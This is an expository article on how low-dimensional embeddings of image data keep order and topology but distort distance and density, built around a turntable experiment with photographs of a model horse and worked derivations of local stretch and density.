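# How low-dimensional embeddings distort density and distance while keeping the topology

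## What an embedding can preserve: order, distance and density

A low-dimensional embedding is a map from complicated data, such as photographs or records of gene activity, to points in a space of few dimensions, often a flat plot. The word also refers to the resulting set of points. Similar items are usually placed near each other, so an embedding can arrange photographs of a turning object in order of rotation, or cells in order of development. The density of the points is harder to interpret because it depends on more than how often each state occurred.

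A rubber band with twenty marks around it, one centimetre apart, shows how order can survive when distance and density do not. If one half of the band is stretched to three times its length and the other half is left alone, the marks keep their order and the band is still a loop. But the gaps on the stretched half are now three centimetres, so that half has a third as many marks per centimetre as the other. Someone who saw only the stretched band could easily suppose that the marks had been drawn unevenly.

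Stretching the rubber band changed the distances between its marks but preserved its topology, the properties that continuous stretching and bending don't change, such as order along a line, loops and connected pieces. A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two points, and a ruler laid along the band supplies one. Density is the share of points per unit length, area or volume, so it is defined only once a metric has been chosen. If a centimetre scale had been printed on the band before it was stretched, the scale would have stretched too, and the marks would still be evenly spaced by that scale.

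### Images as points

Two numbers fix a point on a map. A digital image is a longer list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour, and we can treat the whole list as the coordinates of a single point. In *On Manifold Learning in Plato's Cave*, Lederman and Toader (2023) photographed a turning model horse in colour at 180 by 200 pixels, so each photograph is a point in a space of 108,000 dimensions. The distance formula taught in school still works in that space. The pixel distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers, and it is a metric, as ordinary distance is.

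If the camera and light stay fixed while the object turns a little, most pixel values change slightly, so the point representing the image moves a short distance. As the object keeps turning, the point traces a path. After a full turn, the image is the same as the first, so the path closes.

Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, computed such paths for 13 computer models, each tilted forward and rendered at 500 evenly spaced angles. They viewed the paths in an eight-dimensional embedding fitted to the pixel distances. The chair's path formed a single loop. The car looks much the same after half a turn, so its path followed nearly the same loop twice. A square prism repeats its appearance every quarter turn, so its path went round four times. A prism with a thousand sides was so close to a cylinder that the pictures hardly differed, and its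 path shrank to noise.

The chair's loop is an example of a manifold, a curved space that looks flat close up. Any short piece of the loop is nearly a straight line. The loop has one dimension because one number, the angle, is enough to locate a picture on it, however many pixels the picture has.

An embedding does not always preserve topology. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) gives the usual condition for preserving it. If a map is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, then under mild assumptions the image has the same topology as the original. An interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop and a rectangle becomes a sheet, and each can bend and twist. The map from the chair's angle to its picture meets this condition, but the map for a perfectly square prism does not, because four different angles give the same picture and no analysis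 of the pictures can tell those angles apart.

### Three spaces and two maps

An embedding of photographs is the end of a chain. At the start is the underlying variable, the quantity that generated the data, here the angle of the object; the space of its values is the phenomenon space. The camera turns each angle into an image, and an algorithm turns each image into a point on the plot. Lederman and Toader write the chain with three letters for the spaces and two for the maps:

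$$\mathcal{X} \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \mathcal{Y} \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} \mathcal{Z}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ holds the angles, $\mathcal{Y}$ the images and $\mathcal{Z}$ the embedded points. The function $f$ is the measurement map, and $\rho$ is the embedding step.

Either map can stretch distances unevenly. The measurement map does this when equal turns of the object change the image by unequal amounts. The local stretch is how far the data point moves, in the chosen distance, per unit change of the underlying variable. If one degree of turn moves the image by 2 units at one angle and by 6 at another, evenly spaced angles produce unevenly spaced images before any algorithm is applied. The choice of distance matters as much as the camera does. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out that changing the unit of one feature from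 metres to millimetres, which multiplies every difference in that feature by a thousand, can strongly affect the geometry of a dataset.

The embedding step introduces its own distortion, making distances in the plot differ from those between the images. Meila and Zhang (2023) report in *Manifold learning* that many embedding algorithms contract regions where data are plentiful and stretch regions where data are scarce. They also report that large samples and uniform sampling do not, in general, remove these distortions.

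Separating the two distortions matters in practice because correcting them takes different information. A scientist has both the images and the plot, and can compare them to estimate how much the algorithm stretched each neighbourhood and correct for it. Meila and Zhang describe a general way of doing so. But the scientist does not have the angles, which are what the scientist wants to find. Lederman and Toader note that existing corrections of this type leave any distortion the camera introduced in place, even if they restore the distances between images exactly. When they tried a camera directly above the horse, the measurement map happened to keep the local geometry of the angles, but a scientist could not have known this from the pictures alone. Undoing measurement distortion takes some knowledge from outside the pictures, such as a model of the camera or extra measurements around each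 state.

### Right order, wrong distances

An embedding can preserve the order of points without preserving their relative distances. Suppose that a camera took three photographs at 0, 10 and 30 degrees, and that an embedding places them on a line at positions 0, 4 and 5. The order is correct, but the gaps of 10 and 20 degrees have become gaps of 4 and 1, so the middle photograph, which was closer to the first, is now closer to the third.

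If the camera takes one photograph per degree and the embedding spaces them evenly within each gap, the ten photographs from the first ten degrees occupy 4 units of the line, or 2.5 per unit. The twenty photographs from the next twenty degrees occupy 1 unit. The second region is therefore eight times as dense as the first, even though the photographs were taken at equal angular intervals.

An embedding without distortion would be an isometry, meaning that it preserves distances measured along the manifold, up to a choice of unit. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is an isometry. Stretching a whole rubber band evenly is also one because it only changes the unit, but stretching just half of the band is not.

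Distance is measured along the manifold because a straight line between two data points may pass through states that cannot occur. Meila and Zhang give the example of the ethanol molecule. It has nine atoms, and therefore 27 coordinates, but its shape varies mainly through the rotation of two groups of atoms. A straight line between two of its shapes in the 27-dimensional space passes mostly through arrangements the molecule cannot take. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold, and so passes only through possible shapes.

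Two spaces can have the same topology even when no isometry, or distance-preserving map, exists between them. For example, joining the opposite edges of a square, as in a video game where whatever leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left, makes a "flat torus". It can be mapped smoothly and one-to-one onto the surface of a doughnut. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) explains that no such map preserves distances, because the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees on the flat torus but not always on the doughnut. For embeddings in general, John Nash proved that an isometry into some ordinary flat space exists, but that space may need more dimensions than a plot has, and Meila and Zhang knew of no practical algorithm that reliably finds such an isometry.

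When the underlying variable has several components, a single number no longer describes the stretch, because a map can stretch in one direction and not in another. The Jacobian, the matrix of a map's first derivatives, keeps track of this. For a map that doubles the width of a picture and leaves its height alone, the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant, 2, is the factor by which areas grow, so the density of points scattered over the picture halves. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact change in density for any smooth one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension.

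### Why people read density anyway

If each point in an embedding is one observation, readers are tempted to interpret a crowded region as a common state, two crowded regions with a gap between them as two kinds of thing, and a lone point as a rare case.

Researchers sometimes use the density of points in an embedding to calculate energy. Physicists expect a molecule at a steady temperature to spend more time in shapes with low free energy, so they can estimate a shape's free energy from how often it occurs. *DyVarMap*, a study of variants of a cancer-related protein, estimates an energy surface this way, as minus $k_B T$ times the logarithm of the density of points in a learned two-dimensional space ($k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature). If the embedding artificially crowds points together, the estimated surface will have a valley there that isn't real.

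More often, researchers read the plots by eye. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that print such plots. The text interprets several clusters together in 65% of the papers, for instance by comparing their positions, and interprets whole regions or directions of the plot in 48%. It interprets a single cluster in 32% and outliers in only 7%. The sample is small, and not all of these readings depend on density. But Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretation was common, and they consider comparing clusters, the most frequent task, especially prone to it.

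Embedding plots are still useful. De Bodt and colleagues, many of whom develop embedding methods, defend them as tools for exploration, comparable to a microscope. Their own plots have revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and embeddings also help to catch wrong labels and duplicated samples. They advise testing whatever a plot suggests by means independent of the plot. This works well for a duplicated sample, which one can look up, but less well for a claim about which state is most common, if the independent test starts from the same distances between the same images.

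In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that knowing a dataset's density exactly is not enough to pick out its unusual items without further assumptions, because the density depends on how the items are described. For example, people's heights in centimetres bunch around the middle, with very tall people in a thin tail. Replacing each height with its percentile spreads the values evenly from 0 to 100, which removes the bunch and the tail, yet anyone with the conversion table can recover every height. Calling very tall people rare because of their low density therefore means preferring centimetres to percentiles, and the density gives no reason for that preference.

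Counting the points between fixed landmarks is safer than comparing densities. One person in ten is below the tenth percentile, whatever the scale. Similarly, if the maps are one-to-one, the share of photographs taken between 0 and 10 degrees is the same on the plot as in the phenomenon space. But measuring that share on the plot requires knowing where 0 and 10 degrees are, and usually nobody does, so people use density instead.

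### What different evidence can establish

Mathematical arguments can prove that an uneven stretch changes the density, and by what factor, for every dataset that meets their assumptions, but they cannot establish how uneven the stretch is for a particular camera and object.

Checking both maps against the underlying variable requires an experiment in which that variable is known, such as an object turned through recorded angles. *CryoDRGN-AI*, which presents a program that reconstructs the varying shapes of molecules from electron-microscope images, computes the accuracy of the shape assigned to each image on synthetic datasets, where the true shape is available. Synthetic and turntable data are cleaner than data from a working laboratory, so the size of an effect may not carry over.

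With field data, the structure that existed before measurement is unknown, and quality scores assess only the embedding step. *DMT-Dens* (2026), which presents an embedding method for biological data, reports separate scores for how well each plot preserves nearest neighbours and how well it preserves the ordering of dense and sparse regions. This separation is sensible because a plot can do well on one and badly on the other. But both scores compare the plot with the measured data, so a plot with perfect scores would still reproduce the distortion introduced by measurement.

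Researchers can fully inspect a trained neural network's latent space, the space of internal vectors in which it represents its inputs, but nobody knows in advance which metric the network's representation of a concept should match. Researchers therefore propose one and test it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) compared geodesic distances between a language model's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 with the differences in years. Recent years were disproportionately far apart in the latent space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the network's own behaviour as the standard, correlating geodesic distances inside the network with geodesic distances between its output probabilities. A low correlation in either kind of test rules out a match with the proposed metric, but does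 not show whether the network distorts the concept or the researchers chose the wrong metric.

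## A controlled experiment with photographs of a turning horse

Lederman and Toader tested whether an embedding can be used to find the position in which an object spends most of its time. They put the model horse on a turntable in front of a fixed camera and took 11,000 photographs at uniformly distributed angles, so the correct answer was that the horse spent no more time in one position than in another. Chance could not have produced a substantial imbalance, because even random draws from a uniform distribution would put about 306 photographs in each ten-degree window, with a standard deviation of about 17.

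Lederman and Toader compared the photographs by pixel distance and embedded them in two dimensions with diffusion maps, a method whose coordinates are eigenvectors of a random walk between nearby data points. They gave the algorithm only the images and used the true angles to check the result.

### Two false peaks

The embedding was a closed loop. When each point was coloured by the horse's true angle, the colours ran round the loop in the right order, so anyone could have used the plot to sort the shuffled photographs.

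The measure of density was the number of other points within a distance of 0.05 of each embedded point. These counts would be about equal on an evenly populated loop, but here they had two clear peaks. Points were crowded where the horse stood side-on to the camera and sparse where it faced towards the camera or away from it. Someone with only the plot could reasonably have concluded that the turntable slowed down twice in every turn. If the object had been a molecule, the same plot would have suggested two preferred shapes.

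The geometry of a long, narrow object explains which poses crowd together. Suppose that the horse's nose is 10 centimetres from the axis of the turntable. If the horse starts side-on and turns by five degrees, the nose moves almost straight towards the camera or away from it, and shifts sideways by less than half a millimetre. If the horse starts by facing the camera, the same five degrees carry the nose almost nine millimetres across the picture. The side-on photographs therefore resemble one another more, and pixel distance puts them closer together. (The next section gives the exact relation.)

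### Finding the source of the peaks

Lederman and Toader tested whether diffusion maps alone had produced the peaks by running the same algorithm on the angles themselves, writing each angle as a complex number of magnitude one, a point on the unit circle. This time the density was constant, so the algorithm does not create peaks from an evenly populated circle. The result is also evidence against an uneven sample, because a surplus of side-on angles would have shown up in this density too.

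But the photographs need not trace a neat circle through 108,000 dimensions, and an algorithm that works well on a circle might work poorly on a more contorted curve. So they also counted neighbours among the raw images, before any embedding, and found the same two peaks.

They chose a radius of 9 for this count to make the highest density among the images roughly match the highest density in the embedding. The matching heights are therefore not evidence. But the counts also rise and fall at the same poses as the density in the embedding, which shows that the peaks are already present in the pixel distances between the images before diffusion maps is applied.

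In another control, they placed the camera directly above the horse. The object, the distance and the algorithm stayed the same, but the peaks disappeared.

Equal turns of the horse produce equal pixel distances all the way round because, seen from above, turning the horse simply rotates the picture. The photographs at 90 and 95 degrees are the photographs at 0 and 5 degrees, both rotated by a quarter turn, and rotating two pictures together does not change how much they differ. *The symmetries of image formation by scattering. II. Applications* (2011) gives the corresponding rule for images that a beam forms on a circular detector perpendicular to it, where rotations about the beam's direction leave distances unchanged. With an ordinary camera the rule holds only approximately, since pixels are square and a fixed lamp lights a different side of the horse as it turns.

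The view from above shows that the peaks depend on the camera's position as well as on the horse's shape and the use of pixel distance. The loop itself depends on which differences the distance counts. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (Vigder, Hoyos and colleagues, 2026) presents embeddings for data such as electron-microscope images of molecules, where the rotation of a picture in its own plane is arbitrary and the analyst wants to ignore it. One of its constructions rotates one image to match the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance between them. Applied to the photographs from above, this would make every pair nearly identical, and the even loop that pixel distance gives would shrink almost to a point.

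### Two cameras and two answers

Lederman and Toader then photographed the turning horse with two cameras in different places. Each camera took 1,000 pictures at equal time intervals, and for each picture from the left camera, the right camera took one with the horse at the same orientation. They embedded the two sets separately.

Both embeddings were loops with the angles in the right order, and both had two density peaks, but the peaks fell at different true angles. Photographs from a crowded stretch of the left camera's loop had partners at seemingly arbitrary places on the right camera's loop.

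This is the most damaging result of the experiment because, unlike the other controls, it doesn't depend on knowing the true distribution of angles. We can call the view from above faithful and the view from the side distorted only because we know that the angles were uniform. A scientist who had two cameras but didn't know the angles could still tell that something was wrong, because one horse cannot have had two different sets of favourite positions over the same period. At least one embedding must be misleading about how often the positions occurred, and nothing in the images shows which, though in this experiment both were. A scientist with only one of the cameras would have seen a clean loop with two clear peaks and had no reason to doubt them.

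Sliding, turning or flipping one embedding also cannot make it match the other, because these rigid motions preserve the distances within an embedding, and those distances differ between the two. Turning one loop might line up its peaks with the other's, but it would match pictures from different moments. If the cameras stood at right angles to each other, for example, a quarter turn might align the peaks, but it would pair the horse side-on to the left camera with the horse side-on to the right camera a quarter of a turn later.

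Moving the camera closer to the object rescales the embedding but leaves relative density unchanged. Beaudett and colleagues proved that it multiplies all distances between images by the same factor, provided that the light is uniform and the object is small compared with its distance from the camera. Halving the camera's distance from the object doubles the distances between images. The proof treats images as continuous, so the rule is approximate for images made of pixels. Moving the camera around the object can change relative density because it changes which poses look alike.

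Agreement between two instruments doesn't rule out a problem, even though disagreement reveals one. Two cameras standing next to each other would show nearly the same false peaks. So would two cameras facing each other across the turntable. Their pictures would look quite different, with one showing the horse's left flank when the other showed its right, but both would photograph the horse side-on at the same moments.

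Lederman and Toader compare the two cameras to common laboratory situations. Two teams may process the same data differently before embedding it. Or one team may collect a dataset in two batches, on different days or with differently calibrated instruments, and then try to align the embeddings. A rigid motion may fail to align the embeddings even if the underlying states occurred equally often in both batches.

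### How Lederman and Toader read the result

On their account, the embedding described the images correctly, because the side-on photographs are closer together in pixel distance and the plot shows this. The mistake is to read the plot as a picture of the angles. Their title refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for the objects that cast them.

They call the experiment a cautionary tale, but it isn't an argument against embeddings in general. They think some deformation of the metric is unavoidable except in special cases, but that it isn't always a problem. An embedding that preserves the order of the photographs is enough to sort them, but finding the dominant state requires one that preserves density. They advise considering the distance between measurements before asking a question whose answer depends on it.

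They also acknowledge that the problem sometimes disappears when the measurements themselves are the object of study. An engineer who wanted to compress the film of the horse would be right to treat the side-on frames as crowded and the density peaks as correct, because so many of those frames are near-duplicates.

Lederman and Toader go further and say that, given only the data, the even loop we expect is not objectively better than the uneven ones. We expect an even loop because we know that the horse turned steadily and we usually measure a turn in degrees, but that knowledge and that habit came from outside the photographs. Without them, "equal steps" could just as well mean equal changes in the picture, which the uneven loop shows correctly.

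### Other objects on other turntables

The experiment used one object, one underlying variable, no added noise and one algorithm. This simplicity suits its main purpose, because a single clear exception is enough to refute the rule that crowded regions are common states, and a simple set-up leaves few other explanations for the exception. But one horse is not enough to estimate how large the distortion usually is, and the number and position of the peaks depend on the horse's shape. More variables, noise or another algorithm could increase or reduce the distortion.

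Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) got a quite different result from a closely similar experiment in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, using 72 greyscale photographs of a car at intervals of five degrees. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce each photograph from 110,592 numbers to 11. They then rescaled the vectors to the same length and linked each one to its two nearest neighbours. Path lengths through these links had a nearly linear relation to distances round the circle of camera positions, which they describe as consistent with "little deviation from isometry". Even a plain plot of the first three PCA coordinates showed the photographs roughly equally spaced.

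So a loop of photographs of an elongated object does not have to show peaks as strong as the horse's. Whiteley and colleagues show that when the underlying variable is a position on a circle, their model gives an isometry, up to a choice of unit, if the similarity of two nearby positions depends only on how far apart they are and falls as they separate. The horse seen from above meets this condition by symmetry. The car seems to come close, at least after the processing. The horse seen from the side does not meet it, because a turn of five degrees changes the photograph little at one pose and a lot at another.

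The car may have done so much better because of differences in the object, the camera set-up or the processing. Rescaling the car's vectors may have helped by removing one source of difference between views, for example when the car fills more of the frame from one side than from another. Separating these explanations would require applying one object's processing to the other's images.

The two tests also differ in sensitivity, because a path length adds up the local stretch over many steps, so local variation partly averages out. Suppose the stretch rises and falls twice per turn, by 20% either side of its mean. The densest part of the loop is then one and a half times as dense as the sparsest, yet a quarter turn measures between 79 and 101 degrees, depending on where it starts, and every half turn measures exactly 180. A moderate density peak could therefore look like a little scatter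 about a straight line. Whiteley and colleagues present their analysis as a search for clues and leave formal tests to others. The car is good evidence against distortion by a factor of several, but weaker evidence against distortion of a few tens of per cent.

Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, measure the stretch directly. They took photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, kept 18 views of each, and combined each view with 16 rotations in the picture plane and 16 sizes, giving 92,160 images. Because they know the settings behind every image, they can compare each one with its neighbours on the grid and calculate how much volume in image space a small step in the settings covers. This volume element is the local stretch for several variables.

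They warn that a regular grid of settings is "not necessarily uniform in intrinsic geometry", and the turning horse is one example of this. To get evenly spread images, they either pick images that are far apart or sample in proportion to the volume element. Both methods space the images evenly in pixel distance but usually unevenly in the settings.

A finer grid of settings can make the estimates worse, because at a fixed resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, very small steps change the image mainly through the way edges fall across pixels. Of the quantities tested, the volume element was the most stable as the grid changed. However, it combines the turntable angle with size and rotation in the plane, so it does not isolate the effect that Lederman and Toader studied.

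An embedding can also lose the loop and its order, which the horse's embedding preserved. *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (2026) describes an experiment with 72 photographs of another object on a turntable. When PCA reduced them to three dimensions, two different views that looked similar collapsed together. The paper's own method recovered a single circle, but it needed resampled points to fill the gaps between the photographs. Resampling is a reasonable way to establish the shape of the data, though the density of the filled-in circle then partly reflects the resampling.

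Researchers sometimes use an embedding as the ground truth. Lederman and Talmon made a dataset in which two cameras photographed three dolls turning at different speeds. One camera recorded a rabbit and a bulldog, and the other recorded the same bulldog and a Yoda. *Spectral Graph Filtering for Modality-Specific Representation Learning* (2024) later used 4,050 of these images to test methods for separating what the two cameras share, the bulldog's angle, from what only one of them records. For these tests, the researchers obtained reference angles by cropping the images to one doll at a time, computing a two-dimensional spectral embedding of each set, and taking each point's direction from the centre as the doll's angle.

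This uses position on the loop as a measure of angle. If the dolls behave like the horse, these reference angles are in the right order but unevenly spaced. A method that matches them closely has probably put the dolls' positions in the right order, but a ten-degree step on the reference scale could be an actual turn of five degrees at one pose and fifteen at another.

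## How pixel distance sets the spacing of points

The uneven spacing of photographs of a steadily turning object follows from a short calculation. Let $\theta$ be the angle of the turntable and $p(\theta)$ the density of photographs per unit of angle. The photograph at angle $\theta$ is a point $f(\theta)$ in pixel space. When the angle grows by a small amount $d\theta$, the pixels change a little and the point moves a distance $s(\theta)\,d\theta$, where

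$$s(\theta) = \left\lVert \frac{df}{d\theta} \right\rVert$$

is the local stretch. The derivative $df/d\theta$ is a list of rates, one per pixel, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of their squares.

A share $p(\theta)\,d\theta$ of the photographs comes from this small turn, and those photographs lie on a piece of the path with length $s(\theta)\,d\theta$. Dividing the share by the length gives the density per unit of pixel length:

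$$q(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)}{s(\theta)}$$

This is the change-of-variables formula for a path. If $p$ is uniform, $q$ peaks wherever the image changes slowly, as it did at the horse's side-on poses. Raising the contrast of every photograph multiplies $s$ by the same factor at every pose, so the peaks stay where they were, as they do when the camera moves closer.

An evenly populated loop can be as misleading as an uneven one. If the turntable spends more time at the poses where the image changes fastest, $p$ and $s$ rise and fall together, and $q$ can be flat even though the poses were sampled unevenly.

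### A bright spot on a turntable

Pixel distances between pictures of a horse are too complicated to work out on paper, so this example uses a blurred spot of light. A small glowing ball sits at a distance $R$ from the axis of a turntable, against a black background. In the picture it is a round spot whose brightness at a distance $d$ from the centre is $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, a Gaussian of width $w$. The camera is far away, at an elevation $\alpha$ above the plane of the turntable, and the ball is nearest to it at $\theta = 0$.

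Take two pictures in which the spot's centres are a distance $\delta$ apart. The squared pixel distance is the sum of the two squared brightnesses minus twice the product of the two pictures, added up over all pixels. Each squared picture contributes $\pi w^2$, and the product contributes $\pi w^2 \exp(-\delta^2/4w^2)$, so

$$D^2 = 2\pi w^2\left(1 - e^{-\delta^2/4w^2}\right)$$

For small $\delta$ this is about $(\pi/2)\,\delta^2$, so the pixel distance is about 1.25 times the distance the spot has moved. This ratio does not depend on the spot's width, because a wider spot changes more pixels but changes each of them less.

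The remaining step is to find how fast the spot moves in the picture. Its sideways position is $R\sin\theta$. Its height in the picture varies as $R\cos\theta\sin\alpha$, since a camera near the plane of the turntable sees the front-to-back motion foreshortened. Differentiating both and combining them gives

$$s(\theta) = \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; R\,\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\alpha\,\sin^2\theta}$$

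The stretch is greatest when the ball is moving straight across the picture, at the front and back, and smallest at the far left and far right, as with the horse's nose. The densest part of the loop is therefore $1/\sin\alpha$ times as dense as the sparsest, where $\alpha$ is the elevation. From directly above, the ratio is 1 and the points are evenly spaced. At an elevation of 30 degrees the ratio is 2, and at 10 degrees it is about 5.8.

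With one photograph per degree, the spot shifts in the image by about $R/57$ between neighbouring photographs when it is at the front of the turntable. At 30 degrees of elevation, it shifts by only about $R/115$ when it is at the left or right edge.

The distortion can also mislead a reader of the plot about where the turntable spends the most time per degree. Suppose that it spends 50% more time per degree with the ball at the front or back than with the ball at the sides. Seen from 30 degrees, the points at the sides are still a third denser than those at the front, because the stretch at the sides is half as large.

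At zero elevation the topology is also lost. The spot only slides from side to side, so the ball gives the same picture at the front and at the back, and the loop collapses into a line that the path covers twice. In practice, noise can hide the loop at elevations slightly above zero, where the front and back pictures are only $2R\sin\alpha$ apart.

### Several variables at once

With more than one underlying variable, small changes fill out an area or a volume of the image manifold instead of a length. The Jacobian $J$ now has a row for every pixel and a column for every variable, so it isn't square and has no determinant. The product $J^\top J$ is square. Its diagonal entries are the squared stretches for each variable alone, and the others record how far two variables change the same pixels in the same way. The square root of its determinant is the factor by which the map multiplies a small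 area or volume, so the density becomes

$$q = \frac{p}{\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}}$$

With one variable, $J^\top J$ is $s^2$ and the formula reduces to $p/s$. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives the general formula for any one-to-one smooth map from a few dimensions into many. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) states that the result is a density only on the manifold. A loop has no volume in a space of 108,000 dimensions, so a density in photographs per unit of pixel volume has no useful meaning there.

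Now suppose the ball can sit anywhere on the turntable, with its positions spread evenly over the surface. A small step sideways stretches by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, and a small step towards the camera stretches by $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sin\alpha$. The two steps move the spot at right angles in the picture, so the area factor is the product of the two stretches, $(\pi/2)\sin\alpha$. This factor is the same everywhere on the turntable, so the density stays even whatever the elevation.

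The same camera produces false peaks for a ball on a ring but none for a ball free to move over the whole surface. The ball on the ring keeps changing direction, which changes the stretch along its path, whereas every small square of the surface shrinks by the same amount. An even density does not show that distances are right, because the map still shortens distances in one direction only and so isn't an isometry.

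### Distances that stop growing

The rule that pixel distance is 1.25 times displacement holds only while the two spots overlap heavily. When the spot has moved by its own width $w$, the pixel distance is 6% below the rule, and at a displacement of $2w$ it is about 20% below. It then levels off at $\sqrt{2\pi}\,w$, about $2.5w$. Doubling the displacement from $4w$ to $8w$ raises the pixel distance by less than 1%.

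This saturation happens because pixel distance compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other picture. Once the spots no longer overlap, each is compared only with dark pixels, so moving them further apart doesn't change the distance. For sharp-edged discs, the cut-off is exactly one diameter. Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, point out that all pairs of discs further apart than this have the same pixel distance, so methods that link each image to its nearest neighbours need densely spaced samples.

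In *Manifold Learning in Metric Spaces*, Xu and Singer (2025) calculated how often pixel distances fail to locate a picture of a disc placed at a random angle on a circle and seen from above. If the disc's radius is a fiftieth of the circle's, their formula gives each picture in a set of 100 a 28% chance of showing a disc that overlaps with none of the others. Such a picture is equally far from the other 99, so the pixel distances don't show where on the circle it belongs. With 1,000 pictures, the chance is about three in a million.

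Adding up short steps avoids saturation. Donoho and Grimes show in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space* that when a Gaussian spot moves freely over a picture, the geodesic distance in pixel space is exactly proportional to the displacement, however large. Isomap, an embedding algorithm that estimates geodesic distances from chains of neighbouring points, relies on this. Donoho and Grimes tested it on 100 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a disc at a random position. It recovered the positions almost perfectly, with visible errors mainly where the samples were sparse.

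But geodesic distance keeps any unevenness in the local stretch. For the ball on the ring, seen from 10 degrees, the first 45 degrees of turn from the front move the spot about $0.71R$ along its path in the picture, while the next 45 degrees move it only $0.33R$. Isomap would measure these lengths accurately, so it would still crowd points together at the sides of the loop.

### Sharp edges

The spot had a soft outline, but most objects have sharp ones. The local stretch does not exist for an idealised picture with perfectly sharp edges.

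Take a white square with sides of length $L$ on a black background, and slide it to the right by $\delta$. A strip of area $L\delta$ on the right turns from black to white, and an equal strip on the left turns from white to black. Every pixel in the strips changes by the full amount, however small the shift, so the squared pixel distance is $2L\delta$ and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{2L\delta}$$

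A shift a hundred times smaller gives a pixel distance only ten times smaller. The distance per unit of shift, $\sqrt{2L/\delta}$, therefore grows without limit as the shift $\delta$ shrinks. If a slide is divided into $n$ equal steps, the pixel distances add up to a total proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so the measured length of the path also grows without limit as the steps get smaller. Donoho and Grimes state the general result that sliding any image with edges traces a path of infinite length.

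Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, add that no relabelling of the positions can make the stretch finite. For a path, a finite stretch everywhere would add up to a finite length, but the path's length is infinite. The pixels in real pictures stop the growth, but Wakin and colleagues note that the problem persists down to the finest scale.

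When the ball has sharp edges, the size of a density peak depends on how it is measured. Suppose a sharp-edged white ball replaces the glowing one, the camera stays at 30 degrees, and it takes one photograph per degree. The spot moves twice as far between neighbouring photographs at the front as at the sides, but the pixel distance between them is only $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The number of photographs within a fixed small pixel distance is still twice as high at the sides as at the front, because a fixed pixel distance always corresponds to the same displacement of the spot. For the blurred spot, both methods give a ratio of 2.

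Sampling density also starts to affect path length. If a camera takes four times as many photographs of one part of a slide as of another, the gaps there shrink to a quarter in displacement but only to half in pixel distance. There are also four times as many gaps, so a method that adds them up makes that part twice as long. If the spot were blurred and the photographs closely spaced, the extra photographs would barely change the length.

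Blurring the pictures slightly makes every path length finite again. The lengths still grow as the blur shrinks, but Donoho and Grimes proved that the ratio between two of them approaches a fixed value, and relative density depends only on such ratios. For a black shape on a white background (or the reverse), they found that the squared stretch is proportional to the sum, along the outline, of the squared speed at which each point moves outwards or inwards.

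A disc has the same stretch in every direction, so the sharp-edged ball, once slightly blurred, has the same 2 to 1 ratio as the glowing one. A bar ten times as long as it is wide has a squared stretch ten times as large when it moves broadside as when it moves lengthwise. If a machine carries the bar round a circle while keeping it pointing the same way, like a cabin on a Ferris wheel, the densest part of the loop is about 3.2 times as dense as the sparsest, even when the camera faces the circle straight on. The horse seen from above did not show this unevenness because it turned with the table.

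Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, use a sliding white square as an example of a map with constant stretch, which is correct in this relative sense. They then let the square's size vary along with its position, so the stretch is no longer constant. By the outline rule, the area factor is proportional to the square's width, since a larger square has more edge to move. If every combination of position and width is equally common, pictures of squares one unit wide are five times as dense as pictures of squares five units wide, and an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that small squares are more common.

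The stretch can also change abruptly. Wakin and colleagues consider a square sliding out of the frame at constant speed. While the square is fully in view, both its leading and trailing edges change pixels. Once the leading edge leaves the frame, only the trailing edge does, so the squared stretch halves and the density rises by about 41%. They describe similar abrupt changes in the geometry when a turning cube brings a new face into view.

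### Why the images cannot settle the matter

Since $q = p/s$, an analyst who measures $q$ and knows $s$ can calculate $p$. But finding $s$ requires knowing the angles, and the images alone don't determine them, because any positive density on the loop is the true density under some relabeling of the angle.

To prove this, choose a starting photograph and a direction round the loop. Let $F(\theta)$ be the share of photographs between the start and $\theta$, which rises from 0 to 1 over a full turn. Now choose any continuous positive density $g$ on the circle, with as many peaks as you like, and let $G$ be its running total from the same start. Give the photograph at $\theta$ a new label $\psi$, chosen so that

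$$G(\psi) = F(\theta)$$

Both totals rise steadily from 0 to 1, so each old label matches exactly one new label, and vice versa. Neighbours remain neighbours and the loop still closes. The share of photographs between any two new labels is the difference between their values of $G$, so the new labels have density $g$.

Relabelling also changes the measurement map, which now assigns to $\psi$ the photograph that the old map assigned to $\theta$. The data therefore have two complete explanations, density $p$ with the original camera and density $g$ with the relabelled camera. Both predict the same photographs in the same proportions, so no number of photographs can distinguish them.

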